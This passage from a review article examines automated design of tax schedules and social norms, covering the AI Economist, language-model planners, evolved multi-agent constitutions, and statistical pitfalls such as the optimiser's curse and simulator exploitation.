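In this formula, $G(z)$ is the average weight that society gives to people earning more than $z$, not the Gini index. The term $\alpha(z)$ depends on the shape of the income distribution, and the elasticity $e(z)$ measures how strongly incomes respond to taxes. For instance, if $G$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 2, the best tax rate is 44% when the elasticity is 0.5 and 12% when it is 3.

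The planner learned nearly the same schedule that the formula gives, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the training can find an optimum, at least in an economy where no worker's choices affect another's.

The formula no longer guarantees the best result in Gather-Trade-Build, where agents trade and plan ahead. The AI Economist did better than the formula there on both welfare functions Zheng and colleagues tried. Their utilitarian function is a sum of the agents' utilities that gives more weight to poorer agents.

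| Gain over the Saez formula (2022) | Four agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
| Utilitarian welfare | 8% | 2% |

The 2020 version reported a larger gain, 16%, on equality times productivity with four agents. Part of the difference may come from a stronger comparison in 2022. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity from recent incomes and tax rates. In 2022, they tried many values in the formula and kept the one that worked best, about 3, whereas a standard regression gave an estimate of 0.87.

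Trade helps explain why the regression was so inaccurate. When the planner raised the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the two least skilled agents became poorer, although they never earned that much. The most skilled agent bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the gatherers lost income. The formula assumes that people respond to taxes independently, so it doesn't account for this effect.

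The comparison favours the AI Economist in some ways. The Saez formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities rather than equality times productivity. With ten agents, the US federal schedule often beat the formula on that measure, so the AI Economist's lead over the best alternative may be smaller than 8.6%.

There are also only four agents, so each gets back a quarter of the tax it pays. A 60% rate therefore discourages work only as much as a 45% rate would in a large country. Only the most skilled agent earns enough to reach the 204 to 510 bracket, so that bracket's rate is practically a tax on one agent.

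With four agents, the learned tax schedule has, on average, its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just below and above (9 to 39 and 160 to 510). Zheng and colleagues say they cannot intuitively explain such schedules, and they do not recommend them for real economies. A later section covers their trial with human participants.

### Learned tax avoidance

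Agents with high incomes learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. This works when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% on anything above. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, but one that earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 60. If the two rates were swapped, the first agent would pay 20 coins and the second 60.

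The agents avoided tax in this way under both the Saez schedule and the AI Economist's learned schedule, which have lower rates on some higher incomes, but not under the US schedule, where rates only rise with income. The AI Economist lost more revenue as avoidance increased, yet it still collected more than the alternatives. It could have removed the incentive to avoid tax by choosing rates that rise with income. Either the other benefits of its schedule outweighed the lost revenue, or training did not find a better schedule.

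A designer who watches learning agents can find such a loophole before a rule takes effect, at least if the simulation allows the actions that exploit it.

### Welfare as a value function

The planner's welfare function does the same job as a value function in norm synthesis, since it grades each state of the society. (In reinforcement learning, "value function" usually means something else, an estimate of future reward.) The planner's reward at each step is the change in welfare. These changes add up to the final welfare:

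$$W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{H}(W_t - W_{t-1}) = W_H.$$

Maximising the expected total is therefore the same as maximising alignment, except that the scale differs because productivity has no upper limit. In practice, Zheng and colleagues discount later rewards slightly, so early improvements count for more.

In the two-worker example, the choice of welfare function alone can move the best tax from one end of the scale to the other.

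| What the planner maximises | Best tax rate |
|---|---|
| Total income | 0% |
| Total income times equality | 67% |
| Lower-paid worker's income minus effort | 86% |
| Equality alone | 100% |

In Gather-Trade-Build with four agents, the planner learned similar tax schedules whether it optimised equality times productivity or utilitarian welfare. With ten agents, the schedules differed, and rates were lower overall for equality times productivity.

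Equality times productivity depends only on coins, so a planner that maximises it gives no weight to how hard people work, whereas utilitarian welfare subtracts labour.

### Other ways to train a planner

Later researchers have tried to make the training more general, or to scale it up to larger populations.

Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *ADAGE*, describe the planner as the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the others respond. Their agents observe the rules and learn responses to them, and the two sides take turns to improve their policies. The agents should learn much faster than the planner, so that they have nearly adapted before the rules change again. (The paper asks for a much higher learning rate for the planner, which would have the opposite effect and is probably a slip.)

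Evans and colleagues tested tax design in a simulator based on TaxAI, in which households choose how much to work and save while a government taxes income and wealth. The learned taxes raised household welfare well above the level without taxes. Households worked less and consumed more, but saved a smaller share. They compared the learned taxes only with no taxes, so the test does not show whether the planner does better than a standard tax formula.

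In another test, the planner tried to steady demand by setting a tax of up to 10% on traders who kept entering and leaving a market. The standard deviation of demand fell in seven of nine versions of the market, in the best case from 2.22 to 0.75. The planner could have chosen a tax of zero, so the two failures probably reflect imperfect learning or chance.

A planner can also calculate how the agents' learning will respond to a small change in the rules. The full effect of raising a tax is

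$$\frac{dW}{d\tau} = \frac{\partial W}{\partial \tau} + \frac{\partial W}{\partial a}\,\frac{da^*}{d\tau}.$$

The first term is the effect with behaviour held fixed, and the second is the effect of the agents' response. For the two workers at a 50% tax, the terms are 2.25 and -1.75, so the planner should raise the rate. At 67% they are 2 and -2, which cancel out. Planners that take turns with the workers and ignore the second term keep raising the rate to 100%.

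The calculation is easy here because a formula gives the workers' hours. For neural-network agents, the program would have to trace a tax's effect through many rounds of learning, which needs a lot of memory and computation. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues differentiated through simulations whose agents follow fixed rules, which is simpler. Evans and colleagues leave differentiable versions of their agents to future work.

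With thousands of agents, keeping track of everyone's actions becomes difficult. Mean-field methods replace the individual actions with their average. According to Rawat, TaxAI simulates up to 10,000 households, and all seven multi-agent learning methods its developers tested achieved higher welfare than a genetic algorithm and a classical planning method. But an average can hide differences that matter for equality. If half the households save everything and half save nothing, the average is the same as if everyone saved half.

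*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an average of this kind to help each government estimate its future reward. Governments also observe the average income, wealth and productivity of the richest 10% and the poorest 50%, which partly makes up for the lost detail. The simulation has several countries, and capital moves from those with above-average capital taxes to those with below-average ones. Governments keep their policies fixed for several years at a time while households respond, and capital becomes mobile only gradually during training.

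The table compares their method, MGPPO, with IPPO, in which every agent learns separately and treats the others as part of its surroundings.

| | Two countries: IPPO | Two countries: MGPPO | Five countries: IPPO | Five countries: MGPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP (millions) | 5.16 | **5.37** | **5.29** | 5.21 |
| Income Gini index | 0.277 | **0.263** | 0.360 | **0.294** |
| Wealth Gini index | 0.224 | **0.213** | 0.269 | **0.220** |
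| Household consumption (thousands) | **26.0** | 24.8 | 12.7 | **20.2** |

With two countries, MGPPO raised GDP by 4.1% and lowered the income Gini index by 5.0%. The difference in the wealth index was small enough to be due to chance. With five countries, MGPPO produced the least inequality of the four methods tested, but also the lowest GDP. The highest GDP was 5.64 million.

The governments maximise an equality factor (one minus a Gini index) multiplied by the logarithm of production, so the low GDP does not mean that the method failed. If production is in the units of the table, a 1% rise in the equality factor offsets a fall of about 14% in production. By a rough calculation with the income Gini index, MGPPO scores about 10% higher than the next-best method on this objective with five countries. Without the logarithm, its lead would be about 3%. Guo and colleagues took the logarithm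 to keep the numbers small, but it also makes equality count for much more.

### Learning a model of the population

Planners can use fewer trials if they learn to predict how people will respond. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that infers each agent's hidden traits, such as its skill, from a complete record of its behaviour. The model uses these traits to predict what the society will do next under a given rule, and the planner trains on these predictions as well as in the simulation itself. Because a planner in use has only part of the record, a second network learns to estimate the traits from the behaviour so far.

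In a test with four agents in the AI Economist's world, the planner achieved more equality than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with about the same productivity. A planner using a predictive model without hidden traits also tried to raise equality, but productivity fell sharply.

The mathematical justification assumes that agents with given traits always respond to a rule in the same way. In the tax test, the agents were still learning, so the assumption didn't hold. The planner did well anyway, but a model trained on past behaviour could give it wrong predictions if the agents discovered a new way to avoid taxes.

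### Does the training reach an optimum?

Most of these methods, including the AI Economist, have not been proven to converge. Evans and colleagues note that their alternating procedure converges to the equilibrium they seek if the objectives have strong mathematical structure and the learning rates are suitable. Neural networks in a complex economy do not generally meet such conditions. Among the macroeconomic methods that Rawat reviews, only one, a mean-field method from 2026, has a classical convergence guarantee. The guarantee requires a monotonicity condition, and the method's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ agents, so a hundred times as many agents make the error ten times smaller.

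Even a proof that training converges would not show what it converges to. Evans and colleagues look for policies that no party can improve while the others' policies stay fixed. The 67% tax meets this condition if the two workers' policies respond correctly to any tax. But suppose the workers have only experienced taxes near 100%, and their policies wrongly have them stop work at lower rates. The planner then has no reason to lower the tax, and the workers never find out that their policies are wrong. Random taxes early in training reduce this risk by making agents practise responding to many tax schedules.

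Researchers can test for an equilibrium by training one agent further while keeping the other agents' policies fixed. If that agent finds a way to do better, the policies were not in equilibrium. Failing to find one doesn't prove that they were, because the extra training may have missed an improvement. Rawat describes a model of consumers, firms and a government in which tests of this kind found several quite different approximate equilibria.

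The same rules may lead to a good or a bad equilibrium, as with tax evasion in the last section. A planner that trains with only one group of learners may never encounter the bad one. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review, suggests that a planner could use incentives and penalties to steer people towards the better outcome, for example sustaining a shared fishery instead of exhausting it.

Repeating the training from different random starts can reveal some of these alternatives. When Zheng and colleagues did this, the planner usually learned similar taxes. By their measure, the median distance between tax schedules was 0.15 for runs in the same setting and 0.57 for runs in different settings. But all the runs went through the same stages of training, which may have led them to the same equilibrium even where others exist.

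## Can language models propose and improve the norms?

The planners in the last section set tax rates in a schedule whose form the designers had fixed. Language models can instead search among written rules, so they can produce a kind of rule that nobody had listed. A model reads the current rules and their results, then writes a new version. It can't blend rules as the genetic algorithm blended tax rates, because there is no halfway point between "share what you gather" and "never attack". Simulated agents, usually language models too, receive the new version in their instructions, and the search keeps or discards it based on a score for the resulting society.

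### Evolving a constitution

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) used this method to write a "constitution", a list of rules in order of priority. Six agents spend 40 turns on a six-by-six grid. Three need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. Each agent sees only the squares around it and takes one action per turn, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, attacking or stealing. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has deposited the least.

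A stability score grades the society:

$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C)$$

$P$ is the average completion of the two projects, $V$ is the share of agents alive at the end, and $C$ is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1.

The search starts from a hostile constitution with rules to sabotage, hoard and look after oneself. It runs for 30 iterations on three separate populations, or "islands", of ten constitutions each. In each iteration, the language model GPT-OSS-120B revises one constitution per island. Its prompt includes the current version's score, productivity and conflict rate, along with questions about whether the rules are specific enough, whether their order is right and whether agents are wasting turns. The new version's score comes from two simulated games, in which GPT-OSS-120B also plays all six agents. Every five iterations, the search copies the best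 fifth of each island's constitutions to the next island, which spreads good ideas without making the populations alike too soon. A full search takes about 180 games and costs $50 to $100.

The table compares the result with three other constitutions. One tells agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, based on principles that the AI company Anthropic uses for its models. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote another in a single attempt.

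| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Actions spent on messages and gifts | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 26% | 0% | 100% | 10.2% | 0 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 62.2% | 0.249 |
| Written by a model in one go | 51% | 33% | 9% | 54.7% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.9% | **0.556** |

The Overseer always removes four of the six agents, so survival cannot exceed one third and the score cannot exceed 0.6. The evolved rules and the helpful, harmless, honest rules have the same survival and conflict rates, so the evolved rules score higher only because their productivity is higher. Kumar and colleagues found that this ranking held when they varied the weights in the score, which was inevitable because the evolved rules are at least as good on all three components.

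The evolved constitution scored 0.577 during the search, which used two games. It averaged 0.556 across ten games including those two, so it must have averaged about 0.551 on the other eight. Scores usually drop somewhat after a search that keeps the best of many noisy results, and this drop is small.

A more serious problem is that the game, as described, doesn't allow 91% productivity. With the eliminations, the agents have 180 turns in total. Gathering one unit takes a turn, and the two projects need 300 units, so productivity could not exceed 60% even if the agents only gathered. The actual program presumably lets them handle several units at once. If all the constitutions were tested with the same program, their ranking may still be right.

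### What the evolved rules promote

| Priority | Rule | What it serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deposit any resource your team needs immediately | Productivity |
| 2 | Keep your deposits above those of your lowest teammate | The agent's own survival |
| 3 | Gather needed resources when carrying none | Productivity |
| 4 | Move towards the resource your team lacks most | Productivity |
| 5 | Give surplus resources to nearby teammates | Helping teammates |
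| 6 | Announce a location only if it has at least two needed resources | Productivity |
| 7 | Do not attack or steal unless attacked in the same turn | Peace |

Most of the rules serve productivity, which has the largest weight in the score. Rule 2 does nothing for the group's survival, because the Overseer always eliminates somebody and one agent can only become safer at another's expense. Rule 5 rarely applies, since rule 1 makes agents deposit anything useful before they can give it away. The rules no longer include honesty, which the score never measured. The stated reason for rule 7 is that avoiding conflict "protects score", so if conflict stopped lowering the score, the search would no longer favour the rule.

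Kumar and colleagues attribute the improvement to specific instructions. Under the honesty rule, an agent carrying wood stopped to announce where it had found the wood, while the evolved rules tell it to deposit the wood. But sending fewer messages helps partly because each message uses up a turn. If agents could talk and work at the same time, the evolved rules might lose some of their advantage. Kumar and colleagues did not test the constitution with single rules removed, so it isn't clear which of the seven rules matter.

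They conclude that even a capable model with full knowledge of the objective cannot match evolution in a single attempt. However, the prompt they printed for Claude omits the stability score. It also limits agents to carrying one resource at a time, whereas the description of the game allows unlimited carrying. The comparison therefore shows that feedback from simulations helps, but not how well Claude would do with the score and a few chances to revise.

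### Testing the rules against opponents

In a follow-up paper, *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed the Overseer, enlarged the grid and split the agents into two rival factions. One faction followed the evolved constitution, and the other followed rules generated by a search. Over 30 generations, the second faction never overtook the first and trailed it by 0.27 on average.

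This is weak evidence that the constitution is robust, because the search missed an easy attack. A hand-written 20-line program, which walks to the nearest opponent and attacks, had killed every agent following the constitution by turn 8. A search for purely hostile rules found nothing nearly as effective. With two games per candidate, that search reached its best result in the fifth generation and then got worse, whereas with five games it stayed effective throughout. In the two-game search, the language model also kept adding productive rules that the score did not reward. A model that drafts norms may therefore bias the search towards the kinds of rules it tends to write, especially when the scores are noisy.

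Changing the game's attack success rates gave the constitution more protection. When lone attacks succeeded 5% of the time instead of 25%, and attacks with an ally nearby succeeded 60% of the time, the rivals' average deficit grew from 0.27 to 0.66. Each of these results comes from a single search, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

### Simulated taxpayers

Language models can also act as both the tax-setter and the taxpayers in tax design, which is a bilevel problem like those in the last section. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 workers based on US census data. Each worker has a skill level drawn from a curve fitted to 2023 incomes, and a persona, written by a language model, with an age, an occupation and opinions about tax. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success, and another is a 45-year-old teacher who thinks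 the wealthy should pay more. The workers repeatedly choose their weekly hours, using a written record of how earlier choices turned out.

A worker's utility rises with income after tax and falls with hours worked. In the main version, it also falls when the language model judges that the persona would be dissatisfied with its taxes. The planner maximises the sum of the utilities, each divided by the worker's income before tax so that poorer workers count for more. As a side effect, a worker who halves their hours doubles their own weight, so measured welfare can rise because people earn less.

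The planner is a language model too. Each tax year, it can change the rates in the seven US brackets by up to 20 percentage points. Its prompt contains past results and the best schedule so far, with instructions to explore at first and later settle on what worked. The models learn only by reading this record, and a run takes a few thousand steps, compared with a billion for the AI Economist. The planner reached 62% of the best known welfare with tax years of eight steps, which gave the workers too little time to adapt, and 90% with tax years of 128 steps.

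The planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over the US federal schedule. Much of this gain may come from the dissatisfaction penalty. Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that a mismatch of one tax bracket halves a worker's utility, which means that satisfying that worker doubles their utility.

A second baseline, called Saez after the tax formula, raised welfare by 114%. It was made by adjusting the planner's schedule and keeping the best variant, so it isn't an independent test of the formula, but it does show that the planner had missed a fairly simple improvement. The Saez schedule also beat the planner's in a version with three brackets and no penalty, again starting from the planner's solution. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that the planner improves on Saez.

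Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 households for 120 months. Each household's prompt gives a person's name, age, city and job, along with their wages, savings, prices and taxes. The model outputs two numbers, for willingness to work and the share of money to spend. Every three months, it reviews its past decisions.

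The planner receives everyone's income and wealth, along with the society's past equality and productivity, and is instructed to build the society it considers best. Wang and colleagues grade the outcome by equality times productivity, but they leave the balance between the two to the planner. In the earlier methods, the designer chose that balance.

The planner did about as well as the US federal schedule and a Saez schedule for the first 40 months, then moved ahead of both. An economy without taxes did worst. The lead largely held when other language models served as the planner, although with GPT-4o it slipped after month 100. But "productivity" here means average wealth, which depends on saving and prices as well as on production. Under the planner, prices rose by about 8% a year, enough to double in a decade, and Wang and colleagues do not mention correcting for this.

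### How much depends on the rules, and how much on the model?

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) kept the traders and their payoffs the same and changed only the market rules. Four buyers and four sellers could each trade one unit per period. A call market collects all the offers before matching them. In a continuous double auction, traders arrive one at a time and accept an offer or post their own. In posted markets, one side names prices and the other chooses among them. In bilateral bargaining, random pairs each exchange a single proposal. The table gives the percentage of possible gains from trade that the traders achieved.

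| Market rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | **88.6** |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Sellers post prices | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Buyers post prices | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

In a simple breakdown, about 32% of the variation among these twenty results comes from the market rule, 22% from the model and 46% from how particular rules and models combine. A designer who tested the rules only on Claude Sonnet would pick the continuous double auction, which is the worst of the five for Gemini.

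Organisations of cooperating agents show a similar pattern. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) turned seven historical governments into procedures for dividing up and reviewing office tasks. For each of three models, the scores of the best and worst arrangements, including a single agent working alone, differed by 57 to 61 percentage points. A procedure based on China's Tang dynasty, in which a reviewer can send plans back for revision, was the best for MiniMax M2.5 at 88% and the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash at 27%. With Kimi K2.5, the reviewer rejected plans so often that 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps shrank to between 8 and 12 points.

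Models also differ in how much they cooperate before anyone gives them rules. In a game about contributing to a common fund, *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) found cooperation rates from 0% for Qwen to 100% for Claude. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) varied the model, the language and the size of the payoffs, and attributed 44.8% of the variation in cooperation to the model alone. A norm may therefore appear to create cooperation only because it was tested on a model that already cooperates.

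### Readable rules, uncertain compliance

Anyone can read the evolved constitution and object to rule 2, which would be much harder with a neural network. But you can't tell from reading a rule how agents will follow it. Kumar and colleagues tested the constitution only on GPT-OSS-120B, the model that wrote it, and part of the benefit came from curbing that model's tendency to send messages. An agent without this tendency might benefit less.

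Writing norms as code removes the doubt about compliance. In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents who share a fishery propose laws as short programs and vote on them. The simulation enforces the laws that pass, so an agent can't exceed a catch limit, however it reads the law. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which the community lasted without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the fishery could not feed everyone, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%.

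The agents often proposed laws that would have left fewer people to feed, then voted them down. In a separate test, votes depended heavily on how the law was presented. Agents supported an exile law 8% of the time when a preview named the person it would remove, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Showing them the full code did not eliminate the difference, even though most of them mentioned the removal when explaining their votes. A law can therefore pass because of how the ballot describes it, even when it is readable and enforceable.

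The simulated citizens are a further weakness when the norms are meant for people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with results from human experiments. Only one matched the average human offer in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject it. None cooperated at a typical human rate in the prisoner's dilemma. Only one reproduced the usual decline over time in people's contributions to a common fund, although a simple formula in which agents contribute when others do reproduced it well.

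A detailed persona can therefore make an agent sound like a person without making it behave like one. This problem especially affects the tax simulations, because their results depend on how people change their work and spending when taxes change. A designer could still use a language model to draft rules, then test the drafts on several different models and on simple agents whose behaviour is fitted to human data.

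## What goes wrong when norms are optimised against a flawed model or measure?

All these searches pick the norms with the best score, but that score can be too high for three reasons. The winning norms may have scored well by chance in their simulations, the simulated society may differ from the real one, or the value function may leave out something people care about. More simulation runs fix only the first problem, because every extra run repeats the same wrong assumption about society or uses the same incomplete value function.

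### Lucky scores

Suppose 100 norm systems are equally good, and the program makes an unbiased estimate of each one's alignment, with a standard error of 0.02. Selecting the system with the highest estimate introduces a bias, because that estimate is probably too high. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 100 will average about 2.5 standard errors, so the chosen system will look about 0.05 better than it is.

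The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse. Their 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) gives figures for the overestimate in a choice among three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart. Both the distance and the overestimate are measured in standard errors.

| Distance between true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance that the winner is really the best |
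|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper had put the overestimate at a distance of 1 at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.

The curse gets worse as the number of options grows. With 30 equally good options, the one that scores best is overestimated by about two standard errors. A full genetic search of the tax model scores about 50,000 candidates. If they were all equally good, the one that scored best would be overestimated by about 4.2 standard errors.

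Elitism can make a lucky score permanent. Suppose norm system A has a true alignment of 0.90 but scores 0.95 by luck, while B's true alignment and score are both 0.93. If the program copies A into the next generation with its old score, B can never overtake it, and A keeps producing offspring. Simulating the five elite candidates again in every generation would prevent this. It would add 2,500 paths to the usual 50,000, or 5% more computation.

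Luck is probably a minor problem in the published tax results. If what happens to each evader is roughly independent of the others, the fairness score of 0.93, estimated from 500 paths, has a standard error of about 0.005. Even the best of 50,000 equally good candidates would then score only about 0.02 too high. Luck is a bigger risk in searches with language models, because each game takes a lot of compute and so fewer can be run per candidate. The search that produced the evolved constitution ran just two games per candidate, though the constitution's score dropped only slightly in further games.

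### Cheap remedies for noise

The simplest remedy is to test the leading candidates again in fresh simulations. A designer could take the top 20 from a search of the tax model and run 10,000 new paths for each. These 200,000 paths are less than 1% of a full search and would cut the standard error from 0.02 to about 0.0045. Picking the best of the 20 still favours candidates with lucky runs, though much less, so an unbiased final score requires one more batch of runs for the winner alone.

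Paired random seeds make comparisons more precise without extra runs. A seed is the number from which a program generates all its random draws. Two norm systems tested with the same seed start with the same distribution of wealth and undergo the same shocks, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the noise.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance*, used TaxAI to compare learned government policies with and without a universal basic income, running both on the same random seeds. When the government aimed for both high production and low inequality, the basic income lowered the Gini index of wealth by an estimated 0.039. With 22 shared seeds (44 runs), the 95% confidence interval for the change was -0.052 to -0.027. Treating the same runs as independent widened the interval to -0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Matching the precision of the paired analysis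 would take about 20 times as many independent runs.

The gain depends on how strongly the two results correlate across seeds. In Sharma's tests, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. If all 100 norm systems in the first example shared their seeds and their results had a correlation of 0.9, the winner's expected overestimate would fall from 0.05 to about 0.016. A negative correlation would make paired comparisons noisier than independent ones. Sharma suggests that the correlations were high because training from a given seed tends to produce a similar fiscal policy with or without the basic income, which may not hold for more radical reforms. Reusing the same seeds throughout a search can also tune the norms to those seeds, so the final test still needs new ones.

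A third remedy is to pull each score towards the average, and to pull noisy scores harder. Suppose the true alignments of the candidates vary around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and a candidate scores $y$ with standard error $s$. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate of its true alignment is

$$\mu + b\,(y-\mu), \qquad b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

If the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.05, a candidate that scores 0.95 with a standard error of 0.05 has $b = 0.5$ and a corrected score of 0.875. Another that scores 0.90 with a standard error of 0.007 drops only to 0.898, which puts it in first place. When all scores are equally noisy, the correction lowers the winner's score but doesn't change the ranking, as commenters noted on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post that recommends this Bayesian approach.

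Automated searches with language models have begun to use such corrections. *SAGE* (2026), which improves the written instructions given to language models, reports successive gains that add up to 29.4%, but warns that this total is too high because each step kept the best of several noisy results. It corrects each gain with the formula above. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the right correction depends on the purpose, since the best method for choosing an option may not be the best for estimating what that option will achieve. A government budgeting for a reform needs the method that best estimates what the reform will achieve.

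### A simulator that is wrong

A search for high scores tends to find the cases where the simulator's errors raise the score most, so the errors do not average out. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls this simulator exploitation.

In the tax model, for example, money grows by 5% a round in the common fund and not at all in private hands. A designer who asked the program to maximise total wealth would get a tax of 100% on everybody, which makes the society 63% richer after ten rounds if nobody evades. This recommendation follows entirely from the model's simplifying assumption about returns. If private investments earned 7% a round, the society would become 97% richer over the same period without the tax.

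A simulator may also have the right structure but the wrong estimate of how strongly people respond to incentives. In the earlier example of two workers, hours rise in proportion to take-home pay per hour, an elasticity of 1. Suppose they actually rise with the cube of that pay, an elasticity of 3. The regression that Zheng and colleagues tried for the Saez formula underestimated the elasticity by about as much. The table gives total income times equality in both cases.

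| Tax rate | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 2.56 | **4.10** |
| 50% | 2.63 | 4.01 |
| 67% | **2.67** | 3.56 |

A planner that assumes an elasticity of 1 sets a tax of 67%. If the elasticity is really 3, this tax scores 13% below the best achievable score, though still much better than no tax.

The time horizon can be wrong too. A rule might bring a benefit of 1 now and a loss of 2 in ten years. A planner that discounts the future by 10% a year counts the loss as 0.70 and adopts the rule, while one that discounts by 2% counts it as 1.63 and rejects it. Rawat finds that almost no research on reinforcement learning in macroeconomics examines the effect of this choice.

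### How fragile are learned policies?

In *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues (2025) trained policies in a simulated economy with households, firms, a central bank and a government. Small changes to the simulator noticeably reduced the policies' effectiveness. Training against an adversary that disturbs the simulation made the policies more resilient, even to kinds of change not included in the training.

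Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, give figures for the AI Economist's world. An earlier version of their work called the method ERMAS. They look for taxes that hold up under the worst plausible behaviour:

$$\max_{\tau}\; \min_{a \in A_\varepsilon(\tau)} W(\tau, a).$$

Here $A_\varepsilon(\tau)$ is the set of behaviours under tax $\tau$ in which no agent could gain more than about $\varepsilon$ by acting differently. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough, the set includes the behaviour of agents who make small mistakes or whose preferences differ slightly from the designer's estimate. To find bad cases, the program trains agents to lower the planner's welfare while limiting how much of their own utility they give up.

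Zhao and colleagues trained the planner on agents with a risk aversion of 0.23, then tested it on agents with different risk aversion and on agents that act more randomly. Higher risk aversion means that the value of extra coins falls faster. The table gives welfare, measured as equality times productivity. Figures are comparable only within a column, because the agents in different columns produce different amounts.

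| Tax policy | Risk aversion 0.23 (as in training) | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.27 | Somewhat random | Very random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US federal taxes | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | **270** | 121 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | **189** | 265 | 127 |
| AI Economist | **386** | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Robust planner | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |
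| AI Economist trained on the agents tested | **386** | **683** | **543** | 137 | 263 | **135** |

When the agents' risk aversion rose from 0.23 to 0.27, the AI Economist did 24% worse than no taxes. The robust planner did 33% better than the AI Economist in that case, but about 3% worse with the original agents. In the other four tests, the two were within 3% of each other.

This protection is useful, but weaker than Zhao and colleagues suggest. They write that the robust planner performs within a standard error of the best policy for every type of agent, yet at a risk aversion of 0.27 it scored 164, give or take 9, against 189 for the Saez formula. A wrong simulator also can't fully explain the AI Economist's collapse. The training itself seems to have gone badly, because a planner trained on agents with a risk aversion of 0.27 still scored only 137 with them.

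The bound $\varepsilon$ is also hard to interpret. The tax experiment set it to -30, although an agent's best possible gain from changing its behaviour can't be negative. In practice, $\varepsilon$ was a tuning parameter rather than a measured limit on how irrational taxpayers are.

### Training on many simulators

A designer who is unsure of the elasticity can test each tax in several versions of the simulator. In the two-worker example, a 50% tax loses only about 2% of the achievable score whether the elasticity is 1 or 3, while a 67% tax loses nothing in one case and 13% in the other.

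Maximising the worst score would miss this compromise and set the rate at 67%, where the guaranteed score is highest, at 2.67. This rule protects only the case where the elasticity is 1, because total income is lower in that case. Minimising the largest loss relative to the best tax for each case gives a rate near 50% instead. "Robust to the worst case" can therefore mean protecting against the lowest score or against the largest loss.

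Choosing the range of simulators is also difficult, and *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the field's open challenges. The range should be wide enough to include reality, but not so wide that the norms guard against things that will never happen. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) reports that, in a coordination game, preparing for larger disturbances improved results under a severe shift but worsened them somewhat under normal conditions. Preparing beyond a moderate level brought little further gain.

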